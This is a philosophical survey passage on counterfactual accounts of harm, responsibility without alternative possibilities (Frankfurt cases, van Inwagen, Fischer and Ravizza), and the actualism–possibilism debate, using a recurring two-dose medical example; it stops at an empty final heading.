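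This account divides the available outcomes into two groups. An act harms the person if it guarantees an outcome in the worse group, and benefits them if it guarantees one in the better group. An act that could lead to an outcome in either group does neither. In Thieme's example of preemption, Jill punches an actor called Jack and ruins his career, but she would otherwise have shot him dead. Jack's life after the punch is more like his life if shot than his life if left alone, so the punch harms him regardless of what Jill would have done instead.

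In the two-dose case the best outcome is 10, the worst is 2, and the untreated outcome of 6 is halfway between them. The untreated outcome arguably belongs in the worse group, because the untreated patient declines from 8, as does the patient who gets one dose. If so, only the full cure falls in the better group, and the carer harms the patient either by giving one dose and stopping or by giving nothing. The first dose by itself neither harms nor benefits the patient, because the carer can still give the second. Once the patient has had the first dose, the remaining outcomes are 10 and 2, and stopping is a harm. It makes no difference whether the carer would otherwise have begun the treatment in the evening.

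However, because the dividing line depends on the worst available outcome, adding a terrible option can turn a harm into a benefit. The carer could presumably also give the patient something that causes lasting agony, with a final well-being of, say, −20. On the figures alone, 2 is then closer to 10 than to −20, so stopping after one dose falls in the better group and counts as a benefit. Thieme could appeal to trends again or exclude the terrible option, but excluding it would require explaining which options matter. The definition also covers only the acts of a single agent so far, which leaves out Batman's heart attack, although Thieme thinks it can be extended.

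Thieme (2026), in *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination*, argues that these cases raise a deeper problem for counterfactual accounts than wrong verdicts. Such accounts focus on how some facts would have varied with others. Thieme holds that harm also depends on grounding, the relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another, as a vase is fragile in virtue of how its molecules bond. Thieme argues that no version of the counterfactual account meets this challenge, and proposes a new account in which grounding has a role.

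In *Explaining Harm*, Pitcovski (2022) raises a related objection to how the counterfactual account measures the degree of harm. The account counts every difference in well-being that depends on an event, but Pitcovski argues that some bad states can depend on the event without making it more harmful.

### Golf clubs and other omissions

The counterfactual account misses harms in cases of preemption, and it also seems to count some omissions as harms when they are not. In another of Bradley's cases, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account seems to imply that Batman harmed him merely by failing to give him a present.

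Hanna first replies that the account applies to events, and not giving someone something is usually not an event. A decision is an event, but its absence need not lead to the gift. If Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, then without that decision he might have remained undecided. In the golf club case, though, Batman was going to hand over the clubs, and Hanna accepts that changing his mind harms Robin a little. This is because the Joker seems to harm Robin, and does so only by getting Batman to change his mind. If the Joker harms Robin by depriving him of the clubs, so does Batman.

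In his 2012 defence, Klocksiem instead appeals to how firm the agent's intention was. If Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it, we suspect that his intention was never very firm, and that Jughead would not have received the hat anyway. Hanna agrees when Archie's motive is selfish. But Archie might keep the hat because a pretentious fashion critic mocks it and he fears that Jughead won't like it. In that case, his intention to give it may have been quite stable, and the closest world may be one in which he ignores the critic and gives Jughead the hat.

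One objection to the claim that omissions are not events is that it favours people who never think of others. Tanya de Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, imagines that Batman comes across Robin drowning and it doesn't occur to him to help. Batman makes no decision, so on Hanna's view there is no event by which he harms Robin. If he had thought about helping and then decided against it, he might have harmed him. One can reply that Batman wrongs Robin without harming him, but this moves the problem from harm to wronging without explaining why the drowning seems so different from the golf clubs.

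*Doing Harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) sets out and criticises a fuller answer that Klocksiem proposed in 2022. Klocksiem distinguishes between a harm occurring and an agent *doing* harm. On his view, Robin suffers a harm when he misses out on the golf clubs, but Batman does harm only if he is causally or morally responsible for it. Batman is causally responsible if he starts, or contributes substantially to, a chain of causes leading to the final loss. He is morally responsible if he breaches an obligation in causing the loss, or fails in an obligation to prevent or reduce it. Batman is passive and owes Robin no clubs, so he doesn't do harm.

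Duties enter the comparison because, at any moment, someone could have done countless things to make the patient better off, and without a duty, or at least an expectation, we have little basis for singling out one of them. Suppose a visitor to the ward could also have given the patient the second dose. The patient's loss of 8 is the same whether we attribute it to the visitor's inaction or the carer's, but only the carer had clearly taken on the job of preventing it. *Compensating beneficiaries* similarly argues that, for compensation, the relevant counterfactual is sometimes what people ought to have done rather than a guess about what they would have done.

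But if we need to know an agent's duties before we can say whether they did harm, we can't explain those duties by saying that the agent must not do harm. Hanna thinks that Klocksiem's earlier treatment moralizes harm in this way. De Villiers-Botha suggests that effects on well-being distinguish the cases. Drowning destroys something fundamental, while golf clubs are a luxury, and we miss this difference if we define harm without saying what makes a life go well.

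Carlson and colleagues raise other objections to Klocksiem's distinction. They argue that just as an agent who performs a kick kicks, Batman surely harms Robin if he does something that is a harm to Robin. They also ask what Robin's final loss consists in. The most likely candidate is a negative event, such as Robin's *not being happy to degree 10*. But allowing negative events makes harms extremely common. Someone who receives $50, for example, also undergoes the event of not receiving $1,000, and would have been better off without that event.

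In another case, Batman has two new sets of golf clubs and gives Robin the slightly worse set, when he would otherwise have given him the better one. Because Batman acts in this case, Klocksiem's conditions imply that he harms Robin by giving him an excellent present.

The omission problem also gets worse in a sequence. We calculated a harm of 8 from withholding the second dose by assuming that the withholding was an event without which the carer would have given the dose. If we look for an ordinary event instead, the best candidate is the carer's decision to stop. But this carer always stops after one dose, and would presumably have forgotten or been distracted if they had not decided to stop. The decision then makes no difference, and the harm of 8 disappears. If the carer would also have given the first dose in the evening had they not given it at noon, the noon dose does no harm either.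 The patient ends at 2, when the carer could have left them at 6 or 10, yet on the counterfactual account neither the dose nor the decision to stop harms them.

### When nothing settles what would have happened

All these arguments assume there is a fact about how things would otherwise have gone. Pitcovski and Peet (2022) question this in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*. In their first example, Ruth is driving in the woods and plans to toss a coin at the next junction to decide which way to turn. If she turns right, she will probably find treasure, and if she turns left, a gang will probably kidnap and enslave her. She dies before she gets there. The worlds in which she lives and the coin lands heads are no further from ours than those in which she lives and it lands tails. If the rest of her life would have been worth 5 after heads and −5 after tails, there may be no fact about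 whether her death harmed or benefited her.

Pitcovski and Peet find that acceptable for Ruth, but the problem may spread to almost every event. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the laws give only probabilities, and there is a minute chance that a dropped ball will hang in the air. A world where this happens has the same history and laws as ours, so it seems to be among the closest worlds. The standard analysis requires a counterfactual to hold in all the closest worlds, so it is untrue that the ball would have fallen if you had let go.

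Chancy laws of nature create a problem for the counterfactual account of harm. Suppose someone dies at 20. In three of the closest worlds where they survive, the rest of their life adds 2, 4 or 6 to their well-being. In a fourth, a freak quantum event damages their brain and leaves them in constant agony, so the rest of their life is worth −10. Compared with these worlds, the death is anything from a loss of 6 to a gain of 10. We therefore can't say that it definitely harmed them, however unlikely the fourth world is. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic, but Pitcovski and Peet don't think this rescues the account, because there could have been a world with chancy laws, and a genocide there would certainly have harmed its victims.

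The natural response is to ignore freak worlds. We might say that a counterfactual is true if it holds in most of the closest worlds, or that one world is closest as a matter of brute fact and is very probably an ordinary one. The second option fits conditional excluded middle, the principle that either an unflipped coin would have landed heads if flipped, or it would have landed tails. *Illusions of Commutativity*, by Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, re-examines the linguistic evidence that has recently made this principle popular, such as the apparent equivalence of "it's not true that it would have landed heads" and "it would not have landed heads".

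Pitcovski and Peet argue that both responses fail when the unlikely outcome is the one that actually happens. Suppose that, by a fluke, the first dose alone cures the patient, who ends at 10. Without it they would have ended at 6, so the dose benefits them by 4. If the carer had given nothing, however, it would have been true, ignoring flukes, that a single dose would have left the patient at 2, so giving nothing would also have benefited them by 4. Pitcovski and Peet think the best option is to reject the counterfactual account, but they admit that they know of no other account that explains the harm of losing future goods, as in death.

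We could also use probabilities to discount flukes. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, considers rescuing a moral theory from the same problem by using the objective chances of an act's consequences, or the agent's evidence about them. For harm, we could compare what happened with the probability-weighted average of what might otherwise have happened. If the three ordinary futures of the person who died at 20 are equally likely and the fourth is extremely unlikely, the death is a loss of about 4. If heads and tails are equally likely, Ruth's death is exactly neutral, but this is not obviously a better description of her case than saying that there is no fact of the matter.

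In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh of the London School of Economics grants that objections from special cases have limited force, but argues that such gaps make counterfactual accounts wrong about most *standard* cases of harm. In most of them, Wingårdh claims, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event nor true that they would not have been. If so, counterfactual accounts can't truly describe most victims as harmed, because they require the first claim to be true. The argument also applies to versions that remove some state of affairs the event caused rather than the event itself. A believer in conditional excluded middle can insist that one of the two claims must be true, but still has to explain what makes it true.

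Free choices may create the same kind of gap, even without quantum physics. Hanna is sympathetic to the view that there is no truth about what someone would freely have done, only about what they would probably have done. The two-dose case avoids this problem because we stipulate that the carer would stop. Without that stipulation, whether giving nothing benefits or harms the patient depends on whether a carer who started would have finished. If the carer would finish with probability *q*, the average outcome of starting is 2 + 8*q*, which is better than the untreated 6 only if *q* is more than one half. Each further free choice in a longer treatment adds another such probability, so the comparison depends less on what the carer did and more on how reliable we take the carer to be.

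## Whether responsibility requires that the agent could have prevented the harm

On a counterfactual account, how much the carer harmed the patient depends on what the carer *would* otherwise have done, whereas blame seems to depend on what the carer *could* have done. Someone who says "I couldn't help it" relies on the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the example of Kurt, who steals John's lunch. We would normally blame Kurt, but not if a neurological disorder compelled him.

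The relevant alternative may come well before the act. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, van Inwagen (2025) describes an ambulance driver who goes to 78 Downing Street instead of 778 Dowling Street, and someone dies as a result. The driver had taken so much methamphetamine that he couldn't have remembered the right address. We still hold him responsible, because he took the drug voluntarily and knew how it affected him. Defenders of the principle that responsibility requires an alternative usually handle such cases by "tracing" responsibility back to an earlier choice that the agent could have avoided. So when someone acts in several steps, we can't judge a late step only by the options still open at that point.

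### Frankfurt's standby intervener

Both sides in the free will debate generally assumed that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise, until Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that this principle is false. He begins with a case in which Jones has decided to do something for his own reasons, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone, he isn't responsible for the act. But suppose the threat would have been enough to make him do it, but he acts only on his original reasons. Frankfurt thinks Jones is then just as responsible as he would have been without the threat.

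Jones could arguably still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the example. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal this, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, he will make Jones decide and act as Black wants, perhaps by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. As it happens, Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but it would be odd to excuse him because of someone who played no part in what he did.

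Usually, whatever makes an action unavoidable also causes it, as a compulsion does. In Frankfurt's example, Black makes Jones's action unavoidable without causing it. Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons if Black had not been there. Frankfurt concludes that "I couldn't have done otherwise" is a good excuse only if it explains why the person acted. He proposes a weaker principle, that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise.

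Some defenders of the original principle reply that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have refrained from acting *on his own*. John Martin Fischer calls such small alternatives "flickers of freedom" and doubts that they can ground responsibility. If Jones had not acted on his own, Black would have taken control of him, and it is hard to see how that possibility could make Jones responsible for what he actually did.

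### The dilemma defence

Robert Kane, David Widerker and others raise a more serious objection about how Black knows when to step in. He presumably relies on some earlier sign, such as an inclination or a twitch. If the sign determines what Jones will choose, philosophers who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that Jones is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones could have given the sign and still chosen differently, so he had an alternative. Either way, the example isn't a clear case of someone who is responsible but has no alternatives.

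Fischer answers that even if determinism does excuse Jones, Black doesn't, because Black has no effect on what happens. If so, Jones's lack of alternatives doesn't excuse him. Most of Frankfurt's defenders instead try to describe a case in which nothing determines the choice. In Derk Pereboom's example, Joe is considering whether to cheat on his taxes. He could decide against it only if a strong moral reason first occurred to him, and even then he might cheat. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that would make him cheat if it detected such a reason. No such reason occurs to him, and he cheats while the device stays idle. A moral reason could have occurred to him at any moment before the decision, so the absence of one up to that moment didn't determine what he would do. But he couldn't have decided to pay, because the device would have intervened first.

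David Hunt, and Alfred Mele and David Robb, offer cases without the sign. In Hunt's version, Jones's deliberation is undetermined, but something has blocked every neural pathway that could have led to a different decision. Critics respond that blocking every pathway but one seems little different from determining the choice. This objection applies less to Pereboom's case, because Joe's deliberation could still have gone differently, although it couldn't have ended in another decision.

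The dilemma arises only because Black has to control a choice before Jones makes it. Someone who only wants to guarantee an outcome can wait and see what the agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a case from William Rowe. You throw a switch that sends a train onto a track where it kills a dog. If you hadn't, Peter would have thrown the switch. You could have left the switch alone, so you had an alternative, but you couldn't have saved the dog. Rowe holds you responsible for its death.

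### Van Inwagen's prevention principles

Peter van Inwagen argued in 1978 that we need separate principles for what people bring about and what they fail to do. He proposed that someone is responsible for a particular event only if they could have prevented that event, and responsible for a state of affairs only if they could have prevented it from obtaining. A state of affairs, such as *that the dog dies*, is a fact that could come about in different ways. He also proposed that someone is responsible for not doing something only if they could have done it.

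Van Inwagen thinks Frankfurt's argument leaves these principles intact. Suppose Jones votes for a candidate, but Black would have made him do so if he hadn't decided to himself. If events with different causes are different events, Black's intervention would have produced a different event. So Jones could have prevented the event that actually happened, and he may be responsible for it. But the candidate would have got another vote whatever Jones decided, and van Inwagen denies that Jones is responsible for that fact. Similarly, if you see a robbery and decide not to call the police, but unknown to you all the phones in the city are dead, you aren't responsible for failing to call them, though you may be responsible for not trying.

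Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *The Inevitable*, reply with an example in which Sam shoots and kills the mayor because he hates the mayor's tax policy. Sam's friend Jack has secretly put a device in Sam's brain that would have made him go through with it if he had wavered, but he doesn't waver. Fischer and Ravizza find it plausible that Sam is responsible for the fact that the mayor is dead, although he couldn't have prevented it.

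Fischer and Ravizza also discuss how van Inwagen could resist this. He could argue that, in the circumstances, the fact that someone shoots the mayor amounts to the fact that Sam does it either unprompted or because of the device. Sam can no more prevent this than he can prevent its being true that either he shoots the mayor or 2 + 2 = 4, and he clearly isn't responsible for that second fact. Fischer and Ravizza respond that the two facts come about differently. The arithmetic would be true however Sam acted, whereas the mayor would have lived if Sam had not fired and the device had stayed idle.

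They grant that inevitability sometimes excuses. In one case, Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington, and Joan can only deflect it from one part of the city to another. Joan may be responsible for where it lands, but not for the fact that it hits Washington. We therefore need a principle that treats Sam and Joan differently.

Fischer and Ravizza propose that agents are responsible for an outcome if they know enough about what they are doing, don't bring the outcome about solely because they think it inevitable, and bring it about through a "responsive sequence". In such a sequence, the way the agent came to act must be responsive to reasons, meaning that the same kind of deliberation would have led the agent to act differently in at least some situation where there was reason to. The outcome must also be sensitive to the act. To test this, we imagine that the agent acted differently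 while the rest of the process worked as it actually did, without adding new "triggering events", which would have set off another chain of causes leading to the same result. Jack's device never fired, so we keep it idle, and the mayor lives. Elizabeth's missile was already in the air, so it hits Washington whatever Joan does.

*Reply to van Inwagen* quotes a version of the prevention principle that holds agents responsible for a fact only if they were *once* able to act so that it would not have been the case. The reply rejects even this version. For an agent who acts in steps, "once" makes this requirement much easier to meet, because an early chance to avoid the outcome is enough.

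### Failing to prevent harm

Omissions seemed at first to support van Inwagen's view. Matthew sees a child struggling in the sea and rescues it. He deserves praise, even though irresistible guilt would have made him jump in if he had thought of walking away. John sees a drowning child and walks on because he can't be bothered. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. John is to blame for not trying, but it seems wrong to blame him for failing to save the child. In *Responsibility and Failure*, Fischer therefore defended the asymmetric view that people can be responsible for an action they couldn't avoid but not for an omission they couldn't avoid.

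In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer (1997) gives up the asymmetry, partly because of a case that Frankfurt published in 1994. In this case there are no sharks, but if John had begun to consider a rescue, an irresistible desire to do something else would have driven the thought from his mind. John still couldn't have saved the child, yet he now seems as responsible for his failure as Matthew is for his success.

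Fischer explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of control. A driver who steers a car to the right has "guidance control" of it, even if a fault in the steering would have sent it right whichever way they turned the wheel. The driver lacks "regulative control", because they couldn't have made it go anywhere else. Fischer holds that responsibility requires only guidance control, for omissions as well as actions. John lacks guidance control when there are sharks in the water, because the child would have drowned even if John had jumped in. In Frankfurt's version, John has it, because the desire never arose and the child would have lived if John had swum out.

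It is not clear that this distinction can justify treating the two cases differently. *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* (Swenson 2016) describes a series of cases that lead from the sharks to Matthew's rescue. First, the sharks are in a pen, and an observer would release them if John entered the water. Next, there are no sharks, but the observer monitors John's thoughts and is ready to give him an irresistible urge to walk on. Finally, John is replaced by a rescuer whom a kindly observer would have forced to act had he hesitated. In every case, whatever makes the result unavoidable plays no part in what happens, and Swenson finds no principled way to separate the cases. If the free-swimming sharks excuse John, then the rescuer earns no credit for the rescue, and Frankfurt's argument fails.

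Fischer and Ravizza want to treat penned sharks differently from free ones. They exclude the release of the penned sharks because it would be a new triggering event. They don't exclude the free sharks' sensing John in the water, because his own jump would have led to it. But as Swenson points out, his jump would also have led the observer to open the pen.

Randolph Clarke draws the line later in the series, by asking whether the agent could have done the omitted act if they had intended to. John is then excused if sharks, loose or penned, would have stopped him, but not if an observer would have stopped him from forming the intention. Swenson objects that a voter who chooses A thereby refrains from choosing B. If Black would have overridden any intention to vote for B, Clarke's condition implies that the voter isn't responsible for refraining, although Frankfurt's defenders hold the voter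 responsible for choosing A. *La responsabilité pour ce qui est inévitable* restores the symmetry in the opposite way from Fischer, by arguing that people are responsible for the consequences of both actions and omissions only if they could have avoided them.

### From fault to ability

In the 2025 paper, van Inwagen argues for a link between responsibility and ability without using the principle of alternative possibilities. Henry promised to feed a cat but went to Camp David with the President instead, and the cat starved. If the cat's death is Henry's fault, there is something he should have done and didn't. Suppose he should have stayed to feed the cat. Then if Henry had asked whether to stay or go, the right answer would have been "stay". But "stay" can be the right answer only if Henry is able to stay. So if he was never able to act otherwise, the cat's death isn't his fault.

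Van Inwagen then adds a neurosurgeon who would have reversed any decision to stay, but never has to act. He thinks "stay" would no longer be the right advice, since an adviser who knew about the neurosurgeon couldn't sensibly recommend what Henry was unable to do. The argument is convincing about advice, but less so about fault. A follower of Frankfurt can say that the death is Henry's fault because he abandoned the cat for the same reasons he would have had if nobody had been watching him. Some philosophers, including Justin Capes, also question whether someone is blameworthy only if they did what they ought not to have done.

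The conclusion is also weaker than the 1978 principles. It requires only that Henry could at some point have acted otherwise, not that doing what he should have done would have saved the cat. If a thief would have stolen the cat's food anyway, van Inwagen's new argument doesn't by itself rule out blaming Henry, because he could still have stayed and tried.

### When a harm counts as avoidable

Avoidability is also relevant to what we are obliged to do. In *Avoidable harm*, Graham (2020) argues that it matters to the morality of rescue, defensive harm and supererogation (doing more than duty requires). For example, someone who could easily step out of danger seems to have a weaker claim to our help than someone who is trapped.

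Graham counts a harm as avoidable in the relevant sense only if escaping it is both physically possible and morally permissible. If you could escape a falling rock only by pushing a child under it, and doing so would be wrong, you can't avoid the harm in this sense. The person must also accept the harm knowingly and conscientiously, and not out of a desire to avoid acting wrongly.

Graham also considers what it means to be able to do something that takes time. Suppose a good result requires two steps. On a "would" conception of ability, you can now achieve the result only if you would take the second step after taking the first. On a "would-be-able" conception, it is enough that you would then be able to take the second step. Graham holds that permissibility depends on the "would-be-able" conception, and therefore defends possibilism over actualism. This is objective permissibility, which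 depends on the facts rather than on the agent's beliefs.

### A second carer who would have withheld the dose

In the original two-dose case, the carer could have prevented the injury by giving neither dose or both. This carer was able to give the second dose but never would have, so the cure was open to them from the start on the would-be-able conception but not on the "would" conception.

Now suppose a second carer is determined to stop the patient from getting the second dose, and would have taken it away if the first carer had reached for it. The first carer, who doesn't know this, begins the treatment meaning to finish it but loses interest and stops, so the second carer never has to do anything. The table shows the best result the first carer can bring about at each point.

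| Point in the story | Original case | With the second carer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first dose | 10 | 6 |
| After the first dose | 10 | 2 |
| After the carer stops | 2 | 2 |

On this measure, the whole loss in the original case still comes from stopping. In the case with the second carer, stopping causes no loss and the first dose causes a loss of 4. The patient ends at 2 in both cases, and the first carer behaves in the same way for the same reasons.

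On van Inwagen's 1978 principles, the first carer may still be responsible for the fact that the patient ends at 2, because they could have prevented this by never starting. They aren't responsible for the lack of a cure, which they could never have prevented. On Fischer and Ravizza's test, they are responsible for the lack of a cure as well. We leave out the second carer's seizing the dose, because it would be a new triggering event, and without it the patient would have recovered if the first carer had continued. But if the second carer had already poured the dose away, the first would be in the same position as John with the sharks, and responsible only for not trying. It seems strange that the first carer's responsibility should depend on whether the second had already acted or was merely certain to, which is a reason to take Swenson's challenge seriously.

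The strict prevention principle also has the awkward result that sometimes nobody is responsible for a harm. If each carer would have taken the dose away from the other, neither could have cured the patient, so under this principle neither is responsible for the lack of a cure. Fischer and Ravizza make a similar point about two assassins who shoot a president at the same moment. If each assassin's presence excused the other, nobody would be responsible for the death. Formal definitions of responsibility based on an agent's available strategies face the same difficulty.

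Requiring that the agent could have done otherwise is more plausible for wrongness than for blame, provided the requirement applies to the act rather than the harm. If "ought" implies "can", it can't be wrong not to do something you are unable to do. But an act can be wrong even when the resulting harm was inevitable, as long as the agent could have refrained from the act. In Rowe's example, you could have left the switch alone, even though the dog would have died anyway.

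Applied to the second carer, this separates the wrong act from the blameworthy one. Because the cure is unavailable, the best the first carer can do is give nothing, so on an objective view like Graham's, giving the first dose is wrong. Nobody could fairly blame the carer for that, since they had no reason to expect interference and meant to finish. We would blame them for stopping, although it made no difference to the patient, because as far as they knew the second dose would have worked, and they didn't care enough to give it. Blame therefore seems to depend more on whether the agent had reason to think the harm preventable than on whether it was. The same distinction explains why the carer with the mislabelled bottle has a good excuse, although one more dose would have prevented the whole injury.

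## When the agent's own later choices count: what it could do and what it would do

If a second carer would seize the second dose, giving the first is wrong because a cure is impossible. In the original case, the carer could give the second dose but won't. Whether this also makes giving the first dose wrong depends on whether we treat an agent's own future choices as fixed facts to plan around or as options that are still open.

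### Castañeda's puzzle

Philosophers came to this question through a puzzle in logic. In 1968 Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that utilitarianism contradicts itself if we accept the plausible principle that anyone who ought to do both A and B ought to do A and ought to do B. He took utilitarians to hold that an act is obligatory if and only if it would bring about a greater balance of good over bad than any alternative. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tom, a teacher, ought to open the classroom window and shut the door, to let in air and keep out noise. By Castañeda's principle, he ought to open the window and he ought to shut the door. Each act must then do more good than any alternative. If each is an alternative to the other, opening the window must do both more good and less good than shutting the door.

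Lars Bergström replied that two acts are alternatives only if the agent can't do both, so we don't need to compare opening the window with shutting the door. Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal instead attached a time to each act, so that opening the window has to be the best thing Tom can do at one moment, and shutting the door the best thing he can do at the next. They also held that an act is permissible if and only if it belongs to the best series of acts the agent can do.

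Harold Zellner showed that adding times doesn't remove the contradiction. Suppose Tom's best option is to drive to campus and teach, his second best is to lend his car to two people who want to go on a date, and his worst is to drive to campus and skip class, which is what he would do if he drove there. Driving to campus belongs to the best series of acts, so by Castañeda's principle he ought to do it. But driving would turn out worse than lending the car, so by the utilitarian rule it isn't what he ought to do.

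### Professor Procrastinate

The standard example comes from a 1978 paper by Holly Goldman, who now publishes as Holly Smith. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees and doesn't write it, the student will get no offer. Procrastinate is able to write the review, but if she agreed, she would freely put it off until it was too late.

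According to possibilism, an act is obligatory if and only if it is part of the best series of acts that the agent can perform over the rest of her life. Procrastinate therefore ought to agree. Fred Feldman states the view in terms of possible worlds. On his version, we ought at a given time to see to it that something happens if it happens in some world still accessible to us, and no accessible world where it doesn't happen is as good as that one. Michael Zimmerman also defends possibilism and has developed a version that ranks acts by expected value.

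The simplest form of actualism holds that an act is obligatory if and only if what would happen if the agent did it is better than what would happen if she did anything else. If Procrastinate declined, the student would get a second-rate offer, and if she agreed, the student would get none, so on this view she ought to decline. Cohen and Timmerman point out in *Actualism Has Control Issues* that actualists need only hold that facts about what an agent would freely do *can* affect her obligations, while possibilists deny that they ever can.

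### Two notions of ability

The two sides disagree about which kind of ability makes a course of action one of Procrastinate's options, though they can agree about what she is able to do. In 1976 Goldman proposed that an agent can carry out a series of acts if she can take the first step now, would be able to take the second once she had taken the first, and so on. This stepwise ability is close to the "would-be-able" conception that Graham uses to defend possibilism. Procrastinate has it, since nothing would prevent her from writing the review after agreeing to do so.

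By 1978 Goldman no longer thought that moral principles should assess every course within an agent's stepwise ability. An agent may have the stepwise ability to complete a series of actions even though nothing she could want or intend now would lead her to take the last step. Goldman thought such agents "could not make practical use of" an instruction to complete the series. She therefore proposed that an agent can now do something at a later time if and only if she would do it if she now wanted to. Later writers call a course of action *securable* when the agent can now form an intention that would lead her to carry it out.

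Before treatment begins, the carer has the stepwise ability to cure the patient, but the cure isn't securable, because this carer would stop after one dose whatever they intended at the start. The cure becomes securable after the first dose, because the carer then only has to decide to give the second, although they won't.

### Beginning what will end badly

The main objection to possibilism is that acting on the obligations it implies can bring about the worst outcome. If Procrastinate agrees, as possibilism implies she ought to, the student will end up with no offer. The outcome is worse in the example of the ex-partner's wedding, which Cohen and Timmerman discuss in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*. Even if the guest would get drunk there and kill three pedestrians while driving home, possibilism implies that the guest ought to accept the invitation, and the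 same would be true however many people would die.

Possibilists such as Patricia Greenspan and Zimmerman reply by distinguishing unconditional obligations from conditional ones. Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the review, and a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't write it. Possibilists deny that she therefore has an unconditional obligation to decline. As Vessel (2015) explains in *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought*, that inference would be legitimate if Procrastinate could do nothing about whether she writes the review, but she can. According to Zimmerman, if the inference were always valid, acting morally would be "ridiculously easy", because people could replace a demanding duty with a lighter one just by being unwilling to perform the demanding one.

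This reply explains why it seems natural to tell Procrastinate that she should at least decline. But a friend who knows her well would presumably advise her to decline, without adding that she would be doing wrong. Feldman accepts that the friend should give this advice but denies that the advice is true. If hundreds of lives depend on a child's turning right, and the child always does the opposite of what we say, we should tell him to turn left, although he ought to turn right. So the best advice can be false. However, we already agree about which way the child ought to turn, whereas what Procrastinate ought to do is the question in dispute.

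Christopher Woodard argues that possibilism also looks wrong when only the agent's own interests are at stake. Smith would benefit from a flight, but he is afraid of flying and wouldn't board the plane if he bought a ticket, so it seems foolish for him to buy one. Woodard thinks it would be strange if Smith's future refusal mattered to prudence but not to morality. Zimmerman replies that possibilism treats prudence and morality alike, because what matters in both is what the agent can control. This avoids the asymmetry, but it implies that Smith ought to buy a ticket he won't use.

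### Excusing a bad character

Actualism avoids these results, but it lets Procrastinate escape a duty to help just because she is unreliable. It can also recommend terrible acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a murderer who could easily refrain from killing anyone today or tomorrow. If he kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow, but if he kills nobody today, he will kill ten people tomorrow. Actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today.

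This example may be persuasive partly because of the general objection to killing one person to save ten. An actualist who accepts a strict rule against killing needn't rank the murderer's options by the number of deaths. But such a rule doesn't help with the case of Procrastinate, who gets out of a small favour because of her own bad habits.

Possibilism can also be too lenient. In a case from Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson, Apathetic Andy has two equally good courses of action. He can play video games tonight and give his spare money to charity tomorrow, or he can read Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues for such giving, tonight and then donate. If Andy plays games, he will keep the money, but if he reads, he will donate it. Possibilism permits him to play because he could still donate tomorrow. Actualism requires him to read. Actualism is therefore more demanding than possibilism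 when an agent's faults make it useful to work on their character.

Another objection is that actualists hold Procrastinate's failure to write the review fixed at one time but not at another. Once she has agreed to write it, actualists and possibilists both think that she ought to, even though she won't. But before she agrees, actualists treat the same failure as a reason for her to decline. She seems to have control over the failure at both times, since at both times she could act in a way that would avoid it. An actualist can answer that she could avoid it by a single decision only after she has agreed.

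### Obligations that conflict

The simple form of actualism also gives Procrastinate obligations that she can't fulfil together. Agreeing and then writing the review would be better than declining, so she ought to agree and write it. But agreeing would be worse than declining, because she wouldn't write the review, so she ought to decline. Goldman's 1976 theory avoids the conflict by working forwards from the present. It first identifies the best act available immediately, given what would follow, and then the best act that could come after that one. On this theory, Procrastinate ought to decline, and the question of what she should do after agreeing never arises. Jordan Howard Sobel reached a similar result by ranking only the whole lives that the agent could secure by something she can do immediately.

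Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter accept both obligations. On their contextualist version of actualism, what someone ought to do depends on which set of options we are considering. Procrastinate ought to decline if the options are agreeing and declining, but she ought to agree and write the review if the options are complete courses of action. They therefore give up Castañeda's principle, since on their view she ought to agree and write, but it is not true that she ought to agree.

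They argue that Procrastinate could still avoid violating any obligation. If she agreed and wrote the review, it would be false that she wouldn't write it after agreeing, so she would have had no obligation to decline. The blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) objects that this reply requires a definite fact about what she would do. Suppose we know only that she is overwhelmingly likely to put off the review. Even if she agrees and writes it, she was still very unlikely to do so, and so she has violated her obligation to decline. The post concludes that only single acts can be obligatory, because we can't respond to reasons for a whole sequence at once. On this view, Procrastinate ought to decline, although it would be good if she wrongly agreed and then wrote the review.

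Contextualism also has a problem because its verdict depends on how the options are grouped. Suppose someone can go to work, gamble at home or kill somebody at home, and would kill if they didn't gamble. If the choice is between gambling and not gambling, they ought to gamble, although going to work would be better. Jackson and Pargetter can add that if all three options are on the list, the person ought to go to work. But someone deciding what to do needs to know which list to use. Contrastive accounts of harm have the same problem, because they make harm relative to an alternative without selecting one.

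### What the agent can now ensure

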